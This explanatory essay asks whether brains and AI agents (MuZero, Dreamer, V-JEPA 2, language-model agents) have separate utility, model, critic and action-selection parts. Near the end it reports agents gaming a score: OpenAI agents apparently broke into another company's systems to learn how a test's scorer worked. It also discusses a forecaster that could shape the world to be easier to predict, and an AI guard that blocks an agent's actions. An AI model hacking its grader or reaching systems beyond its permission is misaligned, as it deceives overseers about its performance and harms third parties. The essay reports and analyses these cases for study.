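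Other experiments suggest that planned and habitual actions depend on different circuits. In some, experimenters give a rat free food so that pressing the lever no longer affects how much food it gets. According to *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, rats need specific parts of the prefrontal cortex and the dorsomedial striatum to learn how their actions affect what they get. Similar regions in people become more active when their actions have more influence on rewards. Habits depend more on the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum.

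For humans, the best-known test is the *two-step task*, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) gave to 17 people in *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*. Here is one way to picture it:

1. The player chooses door A or door B. Door A usually leads to the red room (70% of the time) and otherwise to the blue room. Door B does the reverse.
2. In the room, the player picks one of two boxes, which may contain money. The chance of money in each box changes slowly over time.

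Suppose the player chooses door A, which rarely leads to the blue room, but ends up there this time and wins. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A led to a win. A player with a model becomes more likely to choose B, because B leads to the blue room more often. The participants' choices fitted a mixture of the two strategies. Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, also fitted a mixture, although theorists had expected it to carry only the model-free signal.

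The result may be weaker evidence about the brain's structure than it first appeared. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed that a learner can imitate planning on this task with habits that depend on the last trial, such as "choose B after winning in the blue room". Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) found that people who received better instructions behaved almost entirely as if they used a model. Some of the apparently model-free choices may therefore have come from people who were planning but had misunderstood the rules.

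### Do the basal ganglia make the choice?

In a common account of the basal ganglia, the output neurons constantly inhibit regions that produce movement. One set of neurons in the striatum, which is part of the basal ganglia, lifts this inhibition for a particular action, and another set strengthens it.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, tested both sets in the tail (the rear end) of the striatum. Their mice heard overlapping tones and had to go to one side if most were low and to the other if most were high. Silencing one set of neurons with light, on one side of the brain, biased the mice towards one choice, and silencing the other set biased them towards the opposite choice. These neurons therefore help determine which action the mice take.

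However, monkeys can carry out well-learned sequences of movements without normal output from the basal ganglia. In *Motor Sequences and the Basal Ganglia*, Desmurget and Turner (2010) temporarily inactivated part of this output. The monkeys made slower and smaller movements but still performed the sequences correctly. The basal ganglia may matter more for learning what to choose, or for setting how vigorously to move, than for making each choice.

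Theorists also don't keep action selection separate from utility. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes a model of the basal ganglia in which the body's current needs affect which action is selected, so a lack of salt directly favours actions that lead to salt.

### Does dopamine look forwards or backwards?

Several papers now challenge the TD account of dopamine. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews evidence that dopamine is involved in learning much more than how valuable a cue is. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in rats as the rats learned that one neutral cue predicts another. Dopamine release in two regions of the striatum tracked errors in these predictions even though no reward was involved, and later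 tracked errors about reward as well. Dopamine in the same regions may therefore help to train both a model and a critic.

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose more radically that an animal that receives a reward looks back to see what usually came before it. Suppose a tone sounds 20 times and a drop of juice follows 15 times. The forward-looking probability of juice given the tone is 15/20, or 0.75. If juice never comes at any other time, the backward-looking probability of the tone given juice is 1. If 15 more drops come at other times, the forward-looking probability stays at 0.75, but the backward-looking probability falls to 15/30, or 0.5. Their algorithm learns backward-looking associations, compares them with how common each cue is, and converts them into predictions.

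In one test by Jeong and colleagues, mice received drops of sugar water at random times. A simple TD learner's response to each drop shouldn't grow with experience, since the drops never become more surprising. The mice's dopamine response did grow, as the backward-looking account predicted. A criticism in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, is that Jeong and colleagues compared their account only with fairly simple TD models.

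*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which mice learned to expect a reward after a cue and then received extra rewards. When nothing announced the extra rewards, the original cue produced less licking and less dopamine. When another cue announced them, neither response changed. In the juice example, the backward-looking probability falls to 0.5 in both cases, so it alone can't explain the difference. A TD model can if it treats the wait between trials as a situation with its own value. Unannounced rewards make waiting more valuable, so the original cue is less of an improvement over waiting. When a cue announces the extra rewards, the model credits them mostly to that cue, so the value of waiting changes less.

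This looks like a good reply to the 2022 paper, though its success depends on choosing suitable states. If theorists can add new states whenever a simple TD model fails, the general theory becomes hard to refute. The backward-looking account has also produced its own predictions. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine rose gradually before a predictable reward when trials came close together, but not when they were far apart.

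Kendig and Bradfield (2022), in *Association learning*, discuss separate work showing that rats need bursts of dopamine to learn that a cue comes after a reward. If a cue stops leading to a reward, an animal stops responding to it but keeps the memory, so the response quickly comes back when the reward does. In the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) argue that backward-looking learning can erase the memory itself. This would be hard for a simple TD model to explain, but other laboratories still have to repeat the result.

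In both accounts, the brain has information about which situations lead to good things. The accounts differ on whether the brain continuously updates a value for each situation, as a critic does, or works out causes when something important happens.

### Learning to repeat an action

Greenstreet and colleagues found a dopamine signal that doesn't seem to carry value. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the opposite side of its body, and a larger or smaller reward than expected didn't significantly change the signal. The researchers identify it as an *action prediction error*. If a mouse is 50% likely to go left after a sound and does go left, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it is 95% likely to, the error is 0.05.

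The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Artificially triggering dopamine release during a choice made the mice more likely to repeat that choice on later trials, but didn't change the current choice. We would expect this if the signal teaches the mouse to repeat its past choices.

A mouse that only repeats its past choices can't learn which side is correct. In a computer model, the repetition system on its own kept choosing at random. A system that learned from reward could solve the task alone, but the two systems together learned faster. Once the reward-driven system had found the right answers, the repetition system stored them. If the reward-driven system's action preferences then faded, the repetition system took over.

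Experiments in the mice fitted this explanation. Silencing neurons in the tail had little effect early in training, but affected choices more and more after the mice passed about 65% correct. An expert mouse may therefore act largely on stored responses, like the forager with its two-row table, although the mouse's brain used reward to learn those responses.

The claim that dopamine in the tail does not respond to reward needs some care, because Greenstreet and colleagues excluded eight mice whose recordings did show reward responses. They judged that the optical fibres had probably missed the tail, and examined the brains of six of these mice to confirm this. Other laboratories have also found no reward responses there, but they did find responses to threats such as air puffs, and have proposed that this dopamine signals errors in predicting danger. Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat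 responses too, and suggest that separate groups of neurons may carry the two signals.

### Signals all over the brain

Recordings from many regions at once make a clear division look even less likely. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), the International Brain Laboratory recorded more than 600,000 neurons in 139 mice as they turned a wheel to report where an image had appeared. Activity related to the coming movement occurred almost everywhere, and responses to reward were also widespread.

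However, a region can receive a signal without using it for the decision. Recordings can show that information is mixed, but finding out which regions the animal relies on usually requires an intervention, such as silencing the neurons.

### Two maps of the brain

Werbos divides the brain mainly by function, while Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides it mainly by whether a part learns. In Byrnes's scheme, the genes mostly hard-wire the *steering subsystem*, and the *learning subsystem* starts with almost no knowledge of the world. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), he uses this scheme to try to explain why rats sometimes revalue salt instantly and sometimes only after tasting it.

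| | Werbos | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Hypothalamus and epithalamus | Hypothalamus and brainstem (steering) |
| Environment model | Cortex and thalamus | Cortex (learning) |
| Strategic evaluation | Limbic system | Predictions from the striatum and other regions, with a final judgement by the steering subsystem |
| Action selection | The cortex proposes and the basal ganglia engage a decision | The cortex proposes a thought, and the steering subsystem's judgement strengthens or discards it |

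The maps put the source of basic needs in the same place and the model in roughly the same place. They differ most on evaluation. Werbos's critic estimates long-run value, whereas Byrnes supposes that the brain makes hundreds or thousands of separate predictions, such as "I am about to taste something sweet" or "I am about to cry". Hard-wired circuits combine these with information about the body. When the salt lever appears, one prediction is that something bad is coming and another is that salt is coming. The steering subsystem detects the lack of sodium and overrides the first prediction.

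This explains why the rats ignored the lever that predicted nothing, and it fits the finding that dopamine tracks errors about neutral cues. But Byrnes designed his account with the salt experiment in mind, so the experiment is not an independent test of it. Werbos's scheme could explain the same behaviour if the model predicted salt and the utility function scored that prediction directly, without relying on the critic's old estimate. In Byrnes's account, the final judgement mixes utility with strategic value, so experimenters shouldn't expect to find a separate signal for each.

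Werbos has also changed his map of the brain considerably. His early designs gave the basal ganglia no role, which he later described as a gaping hole. He then proposed that they make go or no-go decisions about whole tasks. As evidence that the cortex and thalamus contain a model of the environment, Werbos cites an experiment by Nicolelis and Chapin in which some cells in the thalamus predicted the activity of others. After the researchers cut the existing connections, the system learned to predict again. This supports the idea that these regions learn to predict, but it doesn't show that they are the only regions that do.

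### What would a clean division prove?

Functions can be separate even when they share a location. A programmer can change a list of prices without changing a map stored on the same memory chip. Similarly, in the salt experiment, depletion changed how much the rats wanted salt but not what they knew about the lever, even though the two kinds of information came together in the same circuits.

Finding four distinct parts in the mammal brain would show that such a design works and that evolution can build it out of neurons, but not that evolution had no alternative. Rats, monkeys, humans and lampreys all inherited their basal ganglia from a common ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago, so similarities between them are closer to one independent example than to four. Octopuses would be a better test of Pugh's idea of convergence, because their large brains evolved separately from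 ours.

Damage to a part of the brain also doesn't show that every brain needs that part. Mice still learned after Greenstreet and colleagues destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum, though they learned more slowly and never became as accurate as the other mice.

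## What happens when artificial agents are built with or without each part?

The mice that lost dopamine neurons still had brains that had evolved to work with those neurons. Engineers can run a cleaner experiment by building two agents that differ in one part, training both from scratch and comparing the results. This kind of test, called an *ablation*, can show that a part helps with a particular task and amount of training. A better designer might still find a way to do without the part, so an ablation can't show that every agent needs it.

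### Landing an aircraft with and without a model

Some of the earliest comparisons used *adaptive critics*, the family of actor-critic designs that Werbos helped invent. The simpler designs have no environment model, while the more advanced ones use a model to work out how a small change in the action would affect the next state and therefore that state's value.

Werbos reports tests in which Wunsch and Prokhorov trained controllers to land a simulated aircraft. A controller with a critic but no model could do it, and so could a conventional controller that learned no values. When the researchers added noise and shortened the runway by 40%, both controllers crashed every time. A design with a model crashed 60% of the time. Later designs, which also used the model to train the critic, landed successfully 80% of the time. Werbos was promoting these designs, so his account isn't neutral, but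 it makes sense that a model would matter more when the task leaves less room for error.

The model doesn't have to be very good. Shannon, in *Partial, Noisy and Qualitative Models for Adaptive Critic Based Neurocontrol*, trained controllers to make a simulated system follow a moving target. The utility penalised the distance from the target, and the training process used one of several models of how each variable affects the others:

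| Model used in training | Tracking error |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.30 |
| Covers only two of the three state variables | 0.30 |
| Each effect multiplied by a random number from 0 to 2 | 0.37 |
| Gives only the direction of each effect | 0.40 |
| A random number from −1 to 1 added to each effect | 0.53 |
| Each effect wrong by a consistent bias | 0.60–0.75 |

A controller could learn fairly well from a model that only indicated whether increasing one variable would raise or lower another. Random errors did less damage than consistent ones, probably because they partly cancel out over many training steps. Once trained, the controller needs neither the model nor the critic.

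### One decision inside MuZero

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, has all four parts. Its utility is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The rules of the game serve as its environment model, a neural network estimates the value of each position and suggests moves, and a tree search chooses between them. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for the conventional program Stockfish, and didn't lose a game in their match. Good estimates of value and good suggestions can therefore make up for examining far fewer positions, though AlphaZero didn't necessarily use less computation, because each of its evaluations takes much more arithmetic.

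MuZero has to do without the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe how it learns its own model and searches with that. Suppose it is playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man and can go left or right:

1. A *representation function* turns the last 32 screens and actions into a hidden state, which is a large set of numbers.
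2. A *prediction function* uses the hidden state to estimate the value of the situation and give each move a probability. Say it gives left 80% and right 20%.
3. The search simulates possible futures. Say it has already tried left six times, with an average result of 0.50, and right twice, with an average of 0.60. It now scores each move using the formula below, which gives 0.90 for left and 0.84 for right, so it tries left again.
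4. It follows the moves it has already explored until it reaches a new one. A *dynamics function* predicts the reward for that move and the next hidden state, and the prediction function estimates that state's value.
5. The search uses the result to update the averages along the path. If the result is 0.85, the average for left rises from 0.50 to 0.55.
6. After 50 simulations, MuZero picks a move at random in proportion to how often the search tried it. If it tried left 40 times and right 10 times, MuZero goes left with a probability of 80%. Late in training it sharpens these odds, to 99.6% in this case.
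7. The game returns a real reward and a new screen, and MuZero starts again.

Leaving out a term that is tiny here, the score in step 3 is

Q + 1.25 × P × √(total tries) / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average result on a scale from 0 to 1, P is its probability from step 2 and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The second part works like the uncertainty bonus for the berry bushes, except that it favours moves the network already likes.

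In training, MuZero predicts five steps ahead and learns to match the real rewards, the longer-run results and the moves that its search selected. Learning from those moves improves the policy, and the better policy then guides the search. This training does not require the hidden state to resemble the screen.

MuZero has all four parts, but they depend on one another. It predicts value, policy and reward from the same hidden state, and during training, errors in any of these predictions change the model. An engineer therefore couldn't pair one MuZero agent's model with another's value estimates and expect them to work together.

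MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. However, the original version predicts only one next state for each action, so it couldn't plan separately for the two places the forager might reach from the ridge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists later versions that handle random outcomes, and others that learn from recorded data or choose from more complicated sets of actions.

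### How much does search add?

How much search helps depends heavily on the game. KataGo is an open-source Go program similar in design to AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that without search, its network plays like a weak professional, with a rating of about 2,738. Eight simulations per move add about 325 points, enough to win roughly 87% of games against the version without search. With 512 simulations, the program is rated about 1,762 points above the version without search and over 600 points above the best human. These ratings are extrapolated from games between versions of the program, but the effect is so large that moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

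In most Atari games, by contrast, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a trained MuZero played well using its policy alone. More search improved its play slightly, up to about 100 simulations per move.

Search can still matter in such games by improving the training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots and Go on a small board. They set the score of an untrained agent at 0% and that of the full MuZero at 100%:

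| How the agent uses search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Looks only one step ahead, and only to learn | 46.7% |
| Deeper search to improve the policy | 68.5% |
| Deeper search to choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and also to choose moves after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. By the end of training, the policy had learned much of what the search had found, as LeCun's policy module is meant to do. Even the training search could often be shallow, and looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results in Go.

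Extra search after training sometimes lowered scores. With 625 simulations per move, the agents scored a median of 4.7 points less than with their usual number, possibly because errors in the model build up over long simulations. Replacing the learned model with the real game added a median of only about 2 points.

These tests may underestimate how much planning helps, because the agents mostly faced the same kind of situation they had practised. Hamrick and colleagues also tested agents on new mazes in a simple maze game. Search with the real game as its model helped somewhat, but much less than training on such mazes would have, partly because the search still relied on value estimates learned in the old mazes.

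### Search without a good guide

Hamrick and colleagues then changed the search so that it tried every move in turn, ignored the policy's suggestions and chose the move with the highest estimated value. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real game instead of the learned model.

A perfect model therefore doesn't help much if the value estimates are bad for moves the agent rarely plays. Suppose five moves are all worth 0.5, and the agent nearly always plays the first. Its estimate for that move is accurate, but its estimates for the other four could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. If it picks the move with the highest estimate, it will usually pick one it has overestimated. When the moves' true values differ, this can be a terrible choice. The policy's suggestions prevent this by keeping the search close to the moves the agent knows well.

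*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar weakness in MuZero's model, whose predictions were most accurate for the actions the agent usually took and got worse for unusual ones. The researchers then replaced the learned value estimates in the search with simulations that continued with random actions inside the model. With the policy still guiding the search, planning beat the policy alone at balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, but not in the Atari game Breakout. When they also removed the policy's guidance, planning still worked to some extent for the pole but failed completely in the other two tasks.

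The complete MuZero, with its value estimates, beat its own policy in all three games. This suggests that the value network contributed a good deal to MuZero's performance in Breakout, although the two experiments weren't a direct comparison.

These results make it hard to say how much each part contributes to performance. The policy compensates for errors in the model and the value estimates, so removing it hurts performance more than it would in an agent whose other parts were accurate. Jinke He and colleagues suspect that MuZero's model helps mainly by improving how the network represents values and policies, and less by supporting planning.

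### What does it cost to go without a model?

Agents without an environment model can be extremely good. The table compares some of them with MuZero on 57 Atari games, using figures from Schrittwieser and colleagues. A score of 100% is that of a human tester:

| Agent | Environment model? | Frames of play | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | No | 37.5 billion | 1,921% |
| MuZero | Yes | 20 billion | 2,041% |
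| LASER | No | 200 million | 431% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | Yes | 200 million | 731% |

The agent without a model did nearly as well as MuZero with 20 billion frames of experience, which is more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. The gap was much larger with 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. Part of that gap may come from other differences, since MuZero Reanalyze also repeatedly revisits old games to extract better training targets.

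Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's planning-based training with Q-learning, keeping the network size and amount of training the same. On Ms. Pac-Man, the Q-learning version learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. It still matched R2D2, another Q-learning agent, so the lower score wasn't just due to a poor implementation.

OpenAI Five is a more extreme example of learning without a model. In 2019 it beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a complicated team video game, after playing what OpenAI said was the equivalent of 45,000 years against itself. Few tasks outside games and simulators allow that much practice. OpenAI Five learned a value function as well as a policy, so its success is evidence that an agent can do without a model, but not that it can do without strategic evaluation.

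A model reduces the amount of experience an agent needs to learn, but can increase the computation needed for each decision. MuZero runs its network about 50 times to choose each move in Atari and 800 times in board games, while a reactive policy needs only one run.

### Practising in imagination

Dreamer, another DeepMind design, plans during training, before it has to act. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, DreamerV3, which also appeared in *Nature* in 2025. A world model learns to predict the results of each action, and a critic and an actor then train on imagined sequences that the model generates. When the agent plays, the actor chooses actions without looking ahead, but the agent still needs the world model to keep track of the current state.

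DreamerV3 did better than PPO, a widely used method without an environment model, in every group of tasks that Hafner and colleagues tried. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of lessons. Getting a diamond requires finding and making a long series of other items first, and an experienced human takes about 20 minutes to do it. Every DreamerV3 agent trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. Training took nine days on one graphics processor, while an earlier system that learned from human play used 720 processors for nine days.

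Dreamer's imagined sequences are only 16 steps long, or 0.8 seconds of Minecraft. With a discount factor of 0.997, utility just beyond the end of a sequence still counts for about 95% of its full amount. Nearly everything the agent is working towards lies beyond that point, so the critic has to estimate its value. Without a critic, this agent probably could not learn from such short sequences unless something else supplied the same information.

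Experiments with Dreamer also tested whether a model needs utility to learn. Dreamer's model normally learns both by predicting rewards and by reconstructing what the agent sees. Hafner and colleagues stopped one or the other from shaping the model's internal states, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. For the previous version of Dreamer, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports that removing the influence of rewards improved results on 15 games, worsened them on 22 and made no difference on 18.

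MuZero's model, by contrast, learns only from rewards, values and policies. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained it to reconstruct its observations, the model became slightly more accurate, but the agent's behaviour stayed much the same. So a model can be useful with or without much influence from utility. In both designs, the agent needs rewards to learn what to do.

Dreamer 4 goes further in separating learning about the world from acting in it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it on about 2,500 hours of recorded human Minecraft play (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). The agent then practised inside its model of the game and didn't play the real game until the researchers tested it. It got a diamond in 0.7% of attempts and made an iron pickaxe, an important earlier step, in 29%. These rates are low, but learning this way could be valuable for robots, which can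 break things while they practise.

### A robot with a model and no critic

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained V-JEPA 2, a model from LeCun's group at Meta, on over a million hours of internet video, with no rewards or robot actions. They then trained a version to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements, using less than 62 hours of robot recordings.

To give the robot a task, a person shows it a picture of the desired result. The system generates many possible movements, predicts the result of each and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the picture. It measures closeness using the model's internal representations, not pixel by pixel. The system has a model, a utility that a person can change for each task, and a search, but no critic or trained actor.

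The planning system worked on robot arms in two laboratories that hadn't supplied any of the training data. It succeeded in picking up a cup and putting it somewhere else 80% of the time, and 65% of the time with a box. A system that mapped visual input directly to movements succeeded 15% and 10% of the time. The planning system was slow, taking about 16 seconds to plan each movement.

The lack of a critic also limits the robot. To put a cup on the other side of a table, it must first move its hand towards the cup, which may bring the scene no closer to the final picture. A robot that only looks one movement ahead wouldn't start, like the forager that won't climb to the ridge. The researchers therefore gave the robot pictures of intermediate stages, such as a hand holding the cup. This means that people, rather than a critic, worked out which states were strategically valuable and gave the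 robot a new utility for each stage.

### How much of LeCun's and Sutton's plans exists?

V-JEPA 2 provides the perception, world model and planning loop that LeCun proposed in 2022. Dreamer and many other agents have the critic and actor. But the V-JEPA 2 robot needs intermediate pictures because it still lacks the configurator, which is supposed to break a task into subgoals. It also lacks a fixed set of internal drives, since its only "cost" is the distance from a picture. LeCun also wanted models that plan at several levels of detail, from whole tasks down to muscle movements, but researchers have built only limited versions.

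All four of Sutton's components have existed for decades. In 2025 he presented a much more ambitious proposal, *OaK* (short for "options and knowledge"), in which an agent keeps inventing new things to learn about. Put in terms of the forager, it would work roughly like this:

1. The agent discovers a feature of the world that seems useful, such as "being in an orchard".
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about without giving up too much reward on the way.
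3. It learns an option, or block of behaviour, that does this.
4. It learns a model of where the option leads and how much reward it collects.
5. It plans with the option as if it were a single action, and uses what it learns to find more features.

This would give the agent the useful blocks of behaviour that Sutton, Precup and Singh had to supply by hand in their grid of rooms. Researchers can already do steps 3 to 5 in fairly simple settings. Sutton says two other requirements are still unsolved: a good way for an agent to invent its own features, and a neural network that can keep learning reliably for its whole life. Dohare and colleagues (2024), including Sutton, showed that ordinary networks gradually lose their ability to learn when the tasks keep changing. Regularly resetting a few little-used units prevented this in their tests, but a complete OaK agent would need much more.

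### Could we leave out the goals on purpose?

Most engineers leave out a part because they can't build it or don't need it, but Yoshua Bengio wants to leave out goals because he thinks they are dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a *Scientist AI* that explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own. One component would produce theories that could explain the available data, with a probability for each, and a second would use those theories to answer questions.

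One intended use is as a guard on an AI agent. Suppose the agent proposes an action. The leading theory, which has a 90% probability, implies a 0.1% chance of serious harm, and a second theory, which has a 10% probability, implies a 30% chance. The weighted average is about 3.1%, so a guard that blocks anything above 1% would block the action. A guard that used only the leading theory would allow it.

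The whole system still has a utility function of sorts, because people have to decide what counts as harm and where to set the limit. The agent proposes actions, and the Scientist AI supplies the model and some of the strategic evaluation. Dividing the four parts among people and machines is meant to keep the most knowledgeable component from having goals of its own.

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the proposal. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues had already worked out how a cautious predictor could put an upper limit on the probability of harm, and tried the method on a toy problem. As far as is publicly known, nobody has built a full Scientist AI. A real system could not consider every plausible theory of a world as complicated as ours, so it would have to approximate, and it might overlook the theory in which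 a proposed action is harmful.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen made a more basic objection. A system that can choose what to read, which experiments to run and which calculations to do will predict better than one that can't, but to choose well it needs some measure of which choices are better. For example, a system that forecasts epidemics can't examine every possible theory of every virus. If it learns to direct its own thinking, it will have something like a utility function, a model of its own computations and a way of choosing among them.

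This objection seems right about the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the system must have goals about the world. A forecaster could choose its calculations by how much they are likely to improve its answer to the present question. That is still a goal, but a very narrow one, and the forecaster could stop when its time ran out, with no preference about what happened next. A chess program also selects its computations with great skill, and it shows no sign of having goals beyond the game.

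The distinction becomes harder to maintain when the choices have effects outside the computer. Suppose the forecaster can run experiments, and its training rewards accurate forecasts. It could then score well by making the world easier to predict, for example by recommending that everyone stay at home. Forecasts can also change outcomes without any experiments. A prediction that a bank will fail may cause it to fail by leading customers to withdraw their money. Training a system only on predictions that nobody acts on would remove the reward for influencing outcomes, but also some of the most useful feedback.

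Even a predictor with no such incentives is easy to turn into an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to make a lot of money, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could misuse a Scientist AI in this way, so keeping the system free of goals depends partly on who can use it and what they are allowed to connect it to.

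## Do language-model agents have the four parts?

Developers already build agents by connecting a text predictor to a program that carries out what it writes. They usually work in three stages:

1. In *pretraining*, a neural network learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text.
2. In *post-training*, the developers adjust the network so that its answers score well. The score may come from a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. It may also come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.
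3. The developers then put the network in a *tool loop*. Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a bug. The network writes some reasoning and a command, such as "run the tests". The surrounding program runs the command, adds the output to the text and asks the network to continue. The loop ends when the network writes a final answer or the program reaches its limit.

The network's connection strengths normally stay fixed during the third stage, so whatever the agent learns on the job is in the text that has built up. This gives us three places to look for each of the four parts: the training process, the surrounding program and the trained network. The first two are fairly easy to inspect:

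| | In the training process | In the surrounding program |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Scores from a reward model or an automatic check | The user's instructions, and any tests the result has to pass |
| Environment model | Text that records what followed what | A simulator that the agent can call |
| Strategic evaluation | A critic, or a comparison between several answers | A separate scorer for draft plans |
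| Action selection | Updates that make successful answers more likely | The rule for picking tokens, and the tool loop |

Most of the disagreement is about the network.

### Sutton's objection

Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that language models lack both a goal and a world model. He says people have world models, but a language model learns to predict what people would say rather than what will happen. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence which token comes. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, so the model can't find out from a conversation whether it said the right thing. He adds that the model doesn't change when something unexpected happens.

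Patel replied that a model had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and so seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thinks maths is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world.

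Sutton is right about pretraining, but his concession about maths also applies to other tasks. An agent that practises fixing software gets a reward when the tests pass, and its commands change the files it sees next, so this is reinforcement learning by Sutton's definition. His point about surprise is true of the connection strengths, but not of the agent as a whole. An agent that reads that a test has failed will usually try something else, although it loses the lesson once the text is gone, unless the program saves notes.

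*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system designed to use this kind of learning. A language model with fixed connection strengths predicts how proposed AI experiments will turn out. The system runs a few of the most promising ones and adds the results to the records the model reads, which improves its later predictions.

### Does training on reward give the network a goal?

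Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a trained network doesn't necessarily pursue its reward, because of how training uses that reward. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug during training and gets a score of 1. The training program uses the score to adjust the network's connection strengths, which makes the agent more likely to write similar text. The network doesn't receive the score as an input. After training, the developers can delete the scoring program without changing the agent's behavior.

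Something similar is true of people. Heroin would strongly activate anyone's reward system, but most people who have never taken it don't want to.

One reply is that this depends on the algorithm. MuZero predicts rewards and searches for moves that bring more of them, so it represents its reward. Another reply is that an agent that works out how the developers grade it and aims at the grade will sometimes score higher than one that just does the task, and training would then strengthen that aim. Turner thought it unlikely that reward would become an agent's main goal, but recent agents do sometimes pursue the score itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, apparently in large part to find out how the test's scorer worked.

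A network trained on a score can acquire the goal of scoring well, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will. Different goals can earn the same reward in training, as cases of goal misgeneralisation show, so researchers have to study the trained network to find out which goal it has, if any.

### A utility function from thousands of choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers varied the order of the options because models often favour one position. They then fitted a mean utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that the chance of choosing x over y is

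P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to a point. If two outcomes have means of 1.0 and 0.2, for example, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 79% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted this formula better. The largest models had preference cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, whereas random choices would produce cycles in 25%. The models' utilities for gambles were also close to the expected utilities of the prizes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require. In a test with free-form answers to questions such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models picked the option that had the highest utility for them more than 60% of the time.

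Mazeika and colleagues found some unpleasant utilities. They estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although they note that the model may deny this preference if asked directly.

This is good evidence that a utility function describes many of the models' choices. It is weaker evidence that the preferences are complete, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't reveal a preferential gap of the kind Thornley describes. There is also some evidence that the models use these utilities to choose. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This evidence is limited, because a network's activity can contain information that the network doesn't use.

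### What happens outside the questionnaire?

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the exercise with 50 outcomes and five models, but varied the task in which the model made its choices. The model might be writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or answering with no stated task. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average, 60.8% of the outcomes moved significantly in at least one comparison. In the school-essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video-script context and for none in the other three contexts.

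Trhlik and colleagues also calculated the ratio between two outcomes' utilities in each of the five contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. This figure isn't directly comparable with the ten-to-one figure for lives, which comes from comparing numbers of people instead of dividing utilities. A ratio can also change a lot when the lower utility is close to zero.

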